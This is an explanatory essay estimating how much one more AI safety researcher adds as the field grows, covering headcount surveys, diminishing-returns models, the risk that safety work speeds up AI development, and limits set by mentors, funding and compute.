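# The marginal value of an additional AI safety researcher as the field grows

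## What the question means and how large the field is

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, such as developers losing control of a system or a system helping someone build a biological weapon. An AI safety researcher is anyone who does this work for a living, whether through technical research on AI systems or research on governance, meaning laws, standards and the conduct of companies and states. There were at most a few dozen such researchers in 2015. By 2025 the most widely used count was about 1,100, though some people who know the field well would say several thousand.

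A software engineer who is thinking of joining them needs to know what the field would achieve with her in it, minus what it would achieve without her. That difference is the marginal value of a researcher. The average value is everything the field achieves divided by the number of researchers, and it can be a poor guide to the marginal one. Suppose 100 researchers produce 50 useful results a year between them, and 101 would produce 50.2. The average is half a result per person, but the 101st person adds only a fifth of one. A funder choosing between a training programme and, say, more computing time for people already at work is in the same position as the engineer. The field's record to date could be excellent and the next recruit could still add little. (The reverse is possible too, if the recruit happens to be someone who can supervise a dozen others.)

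A few organisations provide much of the advice and money in this area. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that studies which careers do the most good and advises people who want one. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. MATS runs a months-long fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor. The Center for AI Safety does research and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people to grow the field). It also organised the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

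A researcher-year is one year of full-time research by one person, so two people who each work half-time for a year supply one researcher-year. Headcounts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), and the same two people count as one FTE.

Replaceability is the degree to which someone equally good would have done the work anyway. If a laboratory hires one candidate and the runner-up would have done nine-tenths as well, the hire adds only the remaining tenth, plus whatever the runner-up now contributes elsewhere. A bottleneck is the input that would currently raise the field's output most if there were more of it. If a research group has twenty recruits and nobody to supervise them, the bottleneck is supervisors, and a twenty-first recruit will add little.

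Both ideas appear in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting appeal that a manager at Coefficient Giving published in 2026. Grantmakers find and assess projects for a funder. The manager argued that they are the bottleneck because, without one more of them, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. He added that when a strong candidate turns the job down, the organisation often has one fewer grantmaker, because it regularly ends a hiring round with posts unfilled. By his account, a strong candidate is hardly replaceable. He was trying to fill those posts, so he had a reason to put the case strongly, but he was also well placed to know how many stayed empty.

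### Counting the field

Most arguments about the value of an additional AI safety researcher start from the number of people already in the field. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental group with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and with the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000. It concludes that AI risk is neglected, so each additional person can make a bigger difference. On the common assumption that every doubling of a field is worth the same amount, the value of the next person is inversely proportional to the number already there, so a threefold error in the count produces a threefold error in the estimated value.

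The most commonly cited figures come from Stephen McAleese, who published counts in 2022 and September 2025 on web forums used by people in the field. He lists every organisation he can find that does AI safety work, estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each devotes to it, and adds them up. For the first count, he relied on staff pages, LinkedIn and questions to people at the organisations. He also looked through about six months of people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, to include some 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees whom a list of organisations would miss. He counted roughly 300 people in technical research and 100 in non-technical work, or 400 in all. For the second count, he used an AI search tool to find organisations and then visited their websites himself. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical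 ones, and rounded the totals to 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

Taken at face value, the two counts imply growth of about 40% a year for the whole field and 26% on the technical side. McAleese's own fitted rates for the technical side are lower, at 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs. At least part of the gap arises because, in the second analysis, he gave each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, appear in the data from 2010, the year the company began. This method makes the early figures too high, as he agreed when a reader challenged his figure for 2015, and leaves out all growth from existing organisations hiring more people. The true rate on the technical side is therefore probably above 21%.

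For his 2022 forecast, McAleese assumed that each technical organisation had grown in a straight line from nothing to its current size, fitted an exponential curve to the total, and got growth of 28% a year. The curve gave 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about a fifth below the 620 on the new list (604 after later corrections). The error seems to come from the curve starting too low. It implies about 230 people in 2022, when he had counted 300, and growth of 28% a year from 300 gives almost 630 in 2025. His second search also found organisations that the first had missed, which raised the figures for past years as well as for 2025. One reader noticed that the revisions always went upward and inferred that the true 2025 figure would turn out to be 50 to 100% higher than the list showed, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

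Readers found smaller errors in both directions. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, where McAleese had 10. On the non-technical side, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the relevant risks. About 80 of the non-technical FTEs belong to groups that McAleese classes as advocacy, and another 15 belong to Coefficient Giving, listed under its old name. Few of these people are researchers in the sense used here. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff between the two counts is therefore the least reliable part of the series.

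Between McAleese's two estimates, 80,000 Hours published Hilton's (2023) *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, which estimated 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Hilton set unusually clear rules about who counts as working on it. He included researchers, engineers and other staff who work on the problem directly. He excluded people still training for such work, engineers whose systems might be useful to safety researchers, and people working on other harms from AI, even if their work could help indirectly. He made the estimate three times, each from a different starting point.

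| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| An estimate by Gavin Leech that includes a share of academic research | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list, with some organisations reclassified | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean, which gives about 310 technical and 110 other FTEs. McAleese's list is one of the three inputs, so its agreement with this result is weaker support than it looks. The table shows how much the count depends on universities, since the technical estimate that credits a share of academic computer science to AI safety is two to three times the size of the other two. Hilton also guessed that about 800 people work in complementary roles (support staff at the same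 organisations), but the interval runs from 2 to 2,357, so the figure is almost uninformative.

### Who counts as an AI safety researcher

Most of the distance between 1,100 and "several thousand" comes from people who are hard to count from a list of AI safety organisations, most clearly the staff of the AI companies. McAleese's 2025 technical list has 90 people at these companies, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. He based these numbers largely on the companies' published research, and conceded that they could be too low and that many other employees work on safety some of the time. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough tally of the companies' safety staff and concluded that they "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She meant this as a criticism, but a full long-haul aircraft carries some 300 or 400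 people, about four times McAleese's figure. Some of the difference must come from how "safety" staff are defined, because the term can include people who moderate content or test products for ordinary misuse.

Academics are even harder to count. The same member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that some university researchers work almost entirely on AI safety without using the label or belonging to an organisation that does, and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted the first point, giving the example of a researcher on language models who spends part of the week on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and the rest on unrelated evaluation. In principle she should count as half an FTE, but his estimate leaves her out.

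For reasons like these, 80,000 Hours calls the figure of 1,100 a likely undercount and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It doesn't show how it reached this estimate, which is best treated as an informed guess. Its career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, instead says about 1,000 people do research into AI alignment and control, citing McAleese in a footnote. But nearly half of McAleese's 1,100 do non-technical work. His data imply that closer to 600 do technical research, and not all of them work on alignment or control.

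Counts for 2026 are scarce. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a reader extended McAleese's growth curve and got about 1,400 FTEs. He assumed there were 50 grantmakers, which gave 28 FTEs per grantmaker, and asked how grantmakers could be in short supply. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking for herself, replied that 1,400 was probably too low for everyone in technical safety and AI governance. She thought McAleese had undercounted company staff in 2025 and missed academics doing relevant work, and she did not trust extrapolations from his model. She also thought the reader had divided the wrong number, because a grantmaker's workload depends on how many people could be working in the field if somebody funded them, and counts of current staff don't include those people.

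*AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes a project for MATS, carried out that spring, to find every organisation working on AI safety and establish its headcount and annual spending. It relies almost entirely on public information and leaves the totals for a formal report that MATS was expected to publish later in the year. That report should improve on McAleese's list for organisations, but academics outside those organisations will be as hard to count as before.

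A narrow definition can also make the count much smaller. *PSA*, a 2026 post by two people who work in AI safety, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The exceptions it named were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, one newly announced group and some scattered individuals. It said most of the field does less direct work, such as testing what models can do, designing safeguards against models that misbehave, or working on policy. A commenter replied that methods for supervising and understanding current models are likely to stay important as models improve, and that "a few hundred people" do work he would call direct alignment research. The two sides mostly agree about what people are doing but disagree about whether research on today's systems will carry over to much stronger ones, a question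 that counting researchers cannot settle.

For someone choosing a topic, the number of people already working on it may matter more than the field's total. 80,000 Hours estimates that only tens of people focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. The total also doesn't show how many people would be enough. A reader of Hilton's post asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese later replied that a few thousand looked like the minimum, judging by the effort that comparable technical problems took in the past. He has also acknowledged that the answer depends heavily on the comparison, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone.

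McAleese's counts of 400 for 2022 and 1,100 for 2025 are the best pair to calculate with, because one person produced both by roughly the same method. The choice of count greatly affects any estimate for a single year. If each doubling of the field is worth the same amount, using 3,000 instead of 1,100 cuts the value of the next researcher by almost two-thirds, while counting only the 600 technical researchers raises it by more than 80%. Comparisons over time are more reliable. On the same assumption, growth from 400 to 1,100 means the next researcher is worth about 36% as much as in 2022. This holds if both counts missed the same proportion of people. If McAleese searched more thoroughly the second time, the field grew less than his figures suggest and the value of the next researcher fell less.

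## How the value of one more researcher changes with the size of the field

The growth from 400 to 1,100 people cuts the next researcher's value to 36% of its 2022 level only if every doubling of the field is worth the same amount. Other assumptions give quite different figures. Let V be the total value the field produces (catastrophic risk averted, say) and N the number of researchers. Suppose for now that researchers are the only input, so a shortage of mentors, grants or computers never delays their work. The marginal value of a researcher is then the slope of V plotted against N.

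The simplest curve is a straight line, V = aN, on which each researcher adds the same amount, a, however many others there are. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post from 2022, gives the example of a heap of rubbish in a back garden, where the amount hauled away is roughly proportional to the money spent.

A power law has the form V = cN^e, where V is the field's total value, N is the number of researchers, and e is between 0 and 1. Its slope, ecN^(e−1), is approximately the value of one more researcher. With e = 0.5, a field has to quadruple in size to double its value, and the next researcher then adds half as much as before. A logarithmic curve, V = k ln N (ln is the natural logarithm), has the slope k/N. Each doubling of the field adds about 0.69k, whether it grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

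| Curve | Marginal value with N researchers | Total value at 1,100, relative to 400 | Marginal value at 1,100, relative to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a | 2.75 times | 100% |
| Power law, e = 0.5 | 0.5c/√N | 1.66 times | 60% |
| Logarithmic | k/N | 1.17 times | 36% |

With e = 0.8, the marginal value falls only to 82%, and as e approaches zero, the fall approaches that of a logarithmic curve. If the curve has a ceiling, so that no number of researchers could achieve more than some fixed amount, the marginal value eventually falls faster than on a logarithmic curve.

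Under the logarithmic curve, if each doubling of the field lowers the probability of a catastrophe by r, then one more researcher in a field of N people lowers it by r/(N ln 2), or about 1.44r/N. If r is one percentage point, the next researcher lowers the probability by about 1 in 28,000 in a field of 400 people and by about 1 in 76,000 in a field of 1,100. The hard part is estimating r, which the formula takes as given.

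### Why returns should diminish

If researchers can tell even roughly which projects are easy and important, they tend to do those first, and people who join later choose from what remains.

Researchers also duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are 1,000 worthwhile projects and each researcher picks one at random without consulting the others. With 400 researchers, the next one has a 67% chance of picking a project that nobody else has. With 1,100, the chance is 33%, so duplication alone would halve the value of the next researcher. This example overstates the loss because real researchers talk to one another and a second team's check on a result has some value. But researchers also crowd into fashionable topics, which makes duplication worse than random choice would.

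Later recruits may also be less able, if the people best suited to the work joined first. This is different from diminishing returns to researchers of equal ability, but the distinction does not matter to a funder paying for the next recruit. In AI safety, this is probably the weakest of these reasons, because the early recruits came largely from a small circle who had heard the arguments, and the field's greater prominence could since have attracted more able people.

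### Cotton-Barratt's argument for the logarithm

All of this implies that the curve flattens, but doesn't determine its shape. The main theoretical argument for a logarithmic curve comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who made it in a 2014 lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. His argument starts from ignorance about how hard a problem is and relies on almost no facts about how research works.

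He gives each problem a difficulty, D. Nothing happens until people have spent D units of effort on the problem, and at that point they have solved it completely. We don't know D. The cases that interest him are those where we could not guess even its order of magnitude, and he suggests a test: there should be no value X for which we put more than 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X. Our beliefs about D must then be spread widely over a logarithmic scale, and without special knowledge of how the solution will come they should also be fairly smooth. So he approximates them with a flat distribution on that scale, running from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the share of that range already covered:

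Chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is 100 researcher-years and y is a million, each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Once z units of effort have accumulated, the chance that the next unit is decisive is 1/(z ln(y/x)). This has the same form as the slope k/N, with accumulated effort z in place of headcount N.

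Failure so far is also evidence about D. If people have put in z units of effort without success, D must be larger than z, and the chance that the next unit solves the problem becomes 1/(z(ln y − ln z)). In the example, that is about 1 in 6,900 after 1,000 researcher-years and 1 in 46,000 after 10,000. The chance falls by a factor of 6.7 rather than 10 because failure has ruled out the lower values of D and left a narrower range. (The chance starts to rise once effort passes about 37% of y, but only because the formula assumes a hard upper limit.) Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance is then α/z, which is exactly inversely proportional to the effort already made. The constant α depends on how likely very high difficulties are.

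*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extended the claim to a field with many problems. The reasoning, which Cotton-Barratt gives in a companion post, assumes that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that benefits are not strongly correlated with difficulty, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. For example, if ten problems take 1 unit of effort each, ten take 10 and ten take 100, the three groups take 10, 100 and 1,000 units in total, yet each group is worth about the same. Every tenfold increase in effort therefore brings roughly the same benefit, so the actual returns are logarithmic, as well as the expected returns.

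How researchers choose problems has some effect on how quickly returns diminish. If they start with the easiest problems, or those with the most benefit per unit of effort, the logarithmic result holds over the middle of the range. If they know nothing about the problems' difficulty or benefit and work on all of them at once, returns diminish more slowly. Cotton-Barratt modeled the second case in a spreadsheet with 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 divided the marginal value by about 1.4, where a logarithm would divide it by 2. With 200 problems, the figure was 1.9. He doubts that the discrepancy matters much in practice, because it comes from running out of problems to share the effort, and new questions usually arise as a real field develops.

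It is unclear whether AI safety meets these conditions. If a reliable way to control superhuman systems would be worth more than everything else the field could find, the assumption that no discovery is worth far more than the others fails, and the single-problem version is the better guide. The logarithm is also a default for people who know little about the problem. A reply to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* illustrates this with the search for a COVID-19 vaccine. Doubling spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of success, but doubling it from $1 million to $2 million would not, and anyone could have seen this in advance.

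Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be above the logarithmic rate early in a field's life and below it late. He cites one count of leading scientists that fits a square root in young fields and a logarithm in mature ones, though he is unsure how well such counts measure progress. If AI safety is still a young field, the 60% in the table may be more accurate than the 36%.

### Why returns might hold up

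Researchers can take the best problems first only if they know which they are. In a forum discussion of AI risk, one participant doubted that the field had much easy work to exhaust, because it had not yet settled on its basic concepts and methods. Researchers in such a field spend part of their time working out what the questions are, and when they do this well, they create projects for other people.

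Larger groups can also divide the labour. If five researchers each build their own software, run their own experiments and write their own grant applications, a sixth who takes over the software may add more than the fifth did. Donny Feng, in a critique of the usual emphasis on neglected causes, lists other sources of increasing returns: set-up costs that must be paid before a project produces anything, skills that improve with practice, and work that becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *A cause can be too neglected* makes a similar point about set-up costs.

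Feng concludes that most real-world returns follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This seems too strong for research, since Feng's worked examples are solar power and meat alternatives, where much of the gain comes from large-scale production. Even if the pattern holds for AI safety, the slow early stage may be over. Another participant in the discussion of AI risk guessed that any increasing returns lasted for about the first 100 people or $100 million.

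New subfields are a better reason to expect an additional researcher to remain valuable in a field of 1,100 people, because some research only becomes possible once AI systems are capable enough. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists three organisations under evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. All three date from 2023, and by 2025 they had 100 full-time equivalents between them. The only organisation listed under chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, dates from 2025 and had 4 full-time equivalents. Each organisation is listed under a single category, so the true number of people working on chain-of-thought monitoring was higher, but someone joining them was still entering a subfield of far fewer than 1,100 people.

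Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF, a standard method of training language models. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says he expected some follow-up methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most worked poorly on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seem to have begun working on later models. A researcher who took up those methods before the later models existed would have achieved less than one who waited, despite having far fewer competitors.

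Suppose the model's N researchers are split evenly among m subfields, each with the same logarithmic returns. Total value is then mk ln(N/m), and one more researcher adds mk/N. If the number of subfields and the headcount both grow 2.75-fold, the marginal value stays the same. Nobody has shown that subfields have multiplied that fast, and neighbouring ones surely overlap.

### Stakes and tractability

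The constant k is the amount at stake multiplied by tractability, the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Either can change while the field grows. With logarithmic returns, k has to rise 2.75-fold to offset the field's growth from 400 to 1,100, while with square-root returns a 1.66-fold rise is enough. Changes of that size are quite possible. For example, someone who in 2022 gave a 10% chance that dangerously capable AI would arrive by 2035, and who now gives 30%, has tripled their estimate of the stakes of research that could be ready by that date, which more than offsets the field's growth in either case.

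*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers some support for the view that the stakes are rising. It argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to offset the greater harm that a more capable model could do. The graphs are "fake" because they show the writer's informed intuitions rather than measurements.

Some researchers now see less need for further alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it implies that further alignment research could reduce the risk of extinction by at most 5–8 percentage points. If his old estimate had applied in 2022,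 and returns are logarithmic, the next alignment researcher would now be worth about 4 to 7% as much as then. The article also reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

Tractability can also be low when the problem is nearly solved, or so hard that no realistic amount of effort would solve it. Another researcher changes little in either case, and most of the value lies between these extremes.

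These estimates are easy to inflate by accident. *ITN 201*, a 2025 post by the forum writer Lizka, warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when counting the people working on it. An estimate makes this mistake if it includes all of the risk from AI but counts only the staff of AI safety organisations, leaving out university and company researchers whose work also reduces the risk. Lizka also doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the danger from rogue AI close to zero. If so, the total benefit of that research is limited, and estimates of its value should include only the part of the risk it can reduce.

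### Current headcount and accumulated research

Cotton-Barratt's formula measures crowding by all the effort spent so far, while most arguments about AI safety use the number of people working now. The current number is the right measure for duplication, which depends on how many people are looking for the same result at the same time. Total past effort is the right measure for the supply of easy problems, since people who have left the field may have already solved some of them.

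While a field grows at a steady rate, it hardly matters whether we measure its size by headcount or by accumulated researcher-years. Suppose AI safety grew smoothly from 50 people in 2015 to 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The total since 2015 would be about 1,200 researcher-years by 2022 and about 3,250 by 2025, and the value of the next researcher-year would again have fallen to about 36% of its 2022 level. The two measures give different results when growth stops. If the headcount then stayed at 1,100, the accumulated total would double in about three years and the value of a researcher-year would halve, even though the field had not grown.

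Old research doesn't all count equally, however. *ITN 201* points out that estimates often overlook past attempts, including attempts at the same approach someone now proposes. It adds that a new approach can open up easy gains on an old problem, as fracking did for oil and gas, and suggests estimating the value of the new approach separately. Work done in 2016 therefore reduces the value of a researcher studying today's language models by less than the total amount of past research implies.

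### The average is not the marginal value

In 2022, someone considering a career in AI safety published a table estimating its value. In one step, they gave the alignment research community a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided this by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average value of a researcher rather than the value of one more. He argued that a field of 500 people must be well over half as likely to avert the disaster as a field of 1,000, so the last 500 add less than the first 500. He suggested estimating how much each doubling of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort reduces the risk, and mentioned relative reductions of 5 to 10%. The author agreed and added a correction based on what would happen if the field were half its size.

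Suppose a field of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of success, an average of 1 in 10,000 per person, and half as many people would still have an 8% chance. If the chance of success follows a power law, the marginal researcher adds 32% of the average. If it follows a logarithm, so that the last doubling added two percentage points, the marginal researcher adds 29% of the average, or about 1 in 35,000. The author's correction used a marginal value that decays exponentially with the number of researchers, which would give about 18% here. All three curves match the 8% figure for half the field, but their estimates of the marginal researcher's value differ by almost a factor of two.

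Another reader called the objection nitpicky, partly because the field then had well under 500 people, so anyone who joined would be early and worth more than the average researcher. This would be right if a new researcher's arrival caused the later ones to join. If they would come anyway, the field ends up with 1,000 people when she joins and 999 when she doesn't, so the order in which people arrive doesn't matter.

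The reader had a better point about how much researchers differ. If one in ten does ten times as much as each of the others, the mean output is 1.9 times that of a typical researcher. The author argued that a newcomer who doesn't know where she will fall should use the mean. That is reasonable at first, but she will usually learn something about her ability within a year or two and should then revise the estimate.

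### When safety research does harm

All three curves rise, so they assume that an additional researcher never makes matters worse. Many people in the field think some do. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because developers can build faster when they understand and can direct their systems. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) adds bad regulation, activism that turns people against the cause, and weak research that makes companies look safer than they are.

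The best-documented dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method Christiano helped develop that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers built much of what became ChatGPT, and that its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. He notes that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model a hundred times larger trained without it. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he no longer thinks "alignment research", as people now use the term, is reliably good.

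Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, but accepted that such research is not automatically beneficial. In the comments, he argued that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought human-level AI one to four weeks closer. A critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards such systems and would set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and had apparently not been trained with RLHF, as evidence that RLHF had mattered commercially.

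Christiano's point about replaceability is a fair reply, but it applies to benefits too. If someone else would have done the same research a few months later, the researcher caused little of its harm or benefit. The critic complained that people had defended RLHF work by saying it would probably not happen without them, and so could not now call it inevitable. Christiano thinks the bigger argument for harm is that safety-minded people helped train language models at all.

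Research that works as intended could also do harm. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) argues that, without regulation, only cautious companies adopt costly new safeguards, which slow them down and let reckless companies take the lead. The argument fails if the safeguards are cheap or if even reckless companies adopt enough of them, and its author concedes that either is possible. The paper proposes more policy work as the remedy, so if it is right, an additional governance researcher is worth more and an additional technical researcher is worth less.

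These harms matter more as the field grows. If each researcher does a fixed amount of harm, h, the net value of the next one under the logarithmic model is k/N − h, which reaches zero when N = k/h. Suppose the harm was a fifth of the benefit when the field had 400 people. The next researcher would then add nothing once the field reached 2,000 people, and would do net harm beyond that, even though the field as a whole had done much good. But the harm per person may well shrink too, since the first people to develop a method like RLHF presumably speed up AI more than the thousandth person to refine it.

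Schmied tentatively puts the probability that AI safety work has been beneficial overall at perhaps 60%. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, who thinks the odds that his own actions do good are worse than 51 to 49 but still considers AI safety a great cause to work in. These positions are consistent because expected value depends on the size of the good and bad outcomes as well as their odds. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, work with 60 to 40 odds of doing good has one-fifth the expected value of work that is certain to do good.

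## When mentors, money or compute limit what one more researcher adds

Every curve so far is based on the assumption that a new researcher can start work immediately. In practice she needs a salary, someone to supervise her and, for most experiments on AI models, compute (time on specialised computer chips). If she lacks any of these, adding her to the field may not increase its output.

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. The simplest kind has fixed proportions. Take an invented field in which each mentor can supervise four junior researchers, and a junior without a mentor gets nothing done. With M mentors and J juniors:

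Working juniors = min(J, 4M)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Say there are 100 mentors and 600 juniors. The mentors have places for 400, so the 401st junior adds nothing, and nor does any later one. One more mentor adds four working juniors, and so does each further mentor up to the 150th, when every junior has a place.

The logarithmic curve can still apply to such a field if N counts only the people who are able to work. If we ignore the mentors' own research, N is 400, and the next mentor is worth about 4k/400, or k/100. Using the headcount of 700 would give k/700 for any newcomer, which is a seventh of the right figure for a mentor and far too high for a junior.

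The ratio of four juniors per mentor is made up, and real ratios vary a good deal. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, about three fellows per mentor. MATS's *Naci Cankaya*, a page about a former fellow, gives 98 fellows and 57 mentors for summer 2025, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 and 100. These ratios don't show how many people a mentor could handle, because some mentors share projects and MATS's research managers do part of the supervising. MATS also wasn't short of volunteers in 2025, when 115 people applied to be mentors, though some may not have been suitable. The limit is probably also more gradual than in the example. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, which draws on 23 interviews, reports that supervisors are scarce and that the quality of mentoring falls as each takes on more people.

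### When one input can replace another

Most juniors can do some useful work without a mentor. If a supervised junior produces one unit of output a year and an unsupervised one produces 0.25, the next junior adds 0.25 units. The next mentor adds 3, by raising four juniors from 0.25 to 1. If an unsupervised junior produces 0.5 units, the next junior adds 0.5 and the next mentor adds 2. If an unsupervised junior produces 0.8, the next junior and the next mentor each add 0.8. Anything that helps juniors work alone, including AI systems that can debug their code, narrows the gap between what a mentor and a junior add.

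This version still draws a sharp line between juniors who have a mentor and juniors who don't. Real mentors can take a fifth junior and give each of them a little less time. A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for such gradual trade-offs. For J juniors and P places, with four places per mentor and equal weight on the two inputs, it is:

Output = (½P^r + ½J^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

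The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the fixed-proportions one. Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of P times J.) For the invented field with 400 places and 600 juniors, it gives:

| σ | Output added by the next junior | Output added by the next mentor |
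|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.2 |

A mentor is worth about 30 juniors at σ = 0.2, but only about five at σ = 2, barely more than the four places she provides. Two people who agree on the number of mentors and juniors can therefore disagree widely about the value of the next junior if they disagree about how well juniors manage on their own.

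Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for researchers and compute from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. In their simpler model, σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute replace each other easily. Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, since those experiments become more expensive as the models grow. In that model, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that additional researchers add almost nothing without more experiments.

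The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They also studied AI research in general, not safety research specifically. Safety researchers probably differ in how much they depend on compute. Someone who studies behaviour that appears only in the largest models is closer to the second case, while a shortage of compute would hardly affect someone who works on theory or small models.

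### Being short of several things at once

An input constrains a field to the extent that one more unit of it, with all other inputs unchanged, would raise the field's output. Many inputs can therefore constrain a field at once, and the bottleneck is the one with the largest effect. In every row of the table except the first, both mentors and juniors constrain the hypothetical field.

Suppose research requires one mentor for every four juniors. In a field with 100 mentors and 400 juniors, one more of either has no marginal value, but a mentor and four juniors together add four units of output. Someone who tested each input separately would wrongly conclude that the field needed neither.

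Comparing inputs also requires a common measure, usually money. If a mentor costs $400,000 a year and a junior costs $100,000, then at σ = 0.5 an extra $100,000 adds 0.72 units when spent on mentors and 0.32 when spent on juniors. At σ = 2, the figures are 0.56 and 0.45, so the choice matters much less. A funder who could hire unlimited mentors at that price would keep hiring them until the last dollar spent on each input added the same amount. If a large gap persists, something must be preventing her from doing so, such as the years it takes to train a mentor.

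80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defines a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* uses a different definition for organisations, comparing what someone would contribute in the job with what they would contribute by taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating. According to a footnote in that article, this makes an organisation look more talent-constrained when the people it needs would earn little elsewhere. The 2015 definition avoids this problem and fits the production function better.

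*Constraints on effective altruism*, a wiki entry about the movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, contrasts a talent-constrained organisation with a funding-constrained one. Each has ten staff. The first has $5 million a year and has spent a year looking for someone suitable to hire. The second has less than $1 million and can't afford the good people who approach it. 80,000 Hours points out that an organisation can also be short of both talent and money, if its work requires many expensive staff with rare skills, or of neither, if it is limited by management or a lack of good ideas about what to do next.

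Money can also partly make up for a shortage of people, because higher pay draws in some who would otherwise work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. If everyone earned $100,000 before, the wage bill rises from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the newcomer costs $210,000. She may be worth that, but an organisation that can't fill a post at $100,000 could reasonably decline to offer more.

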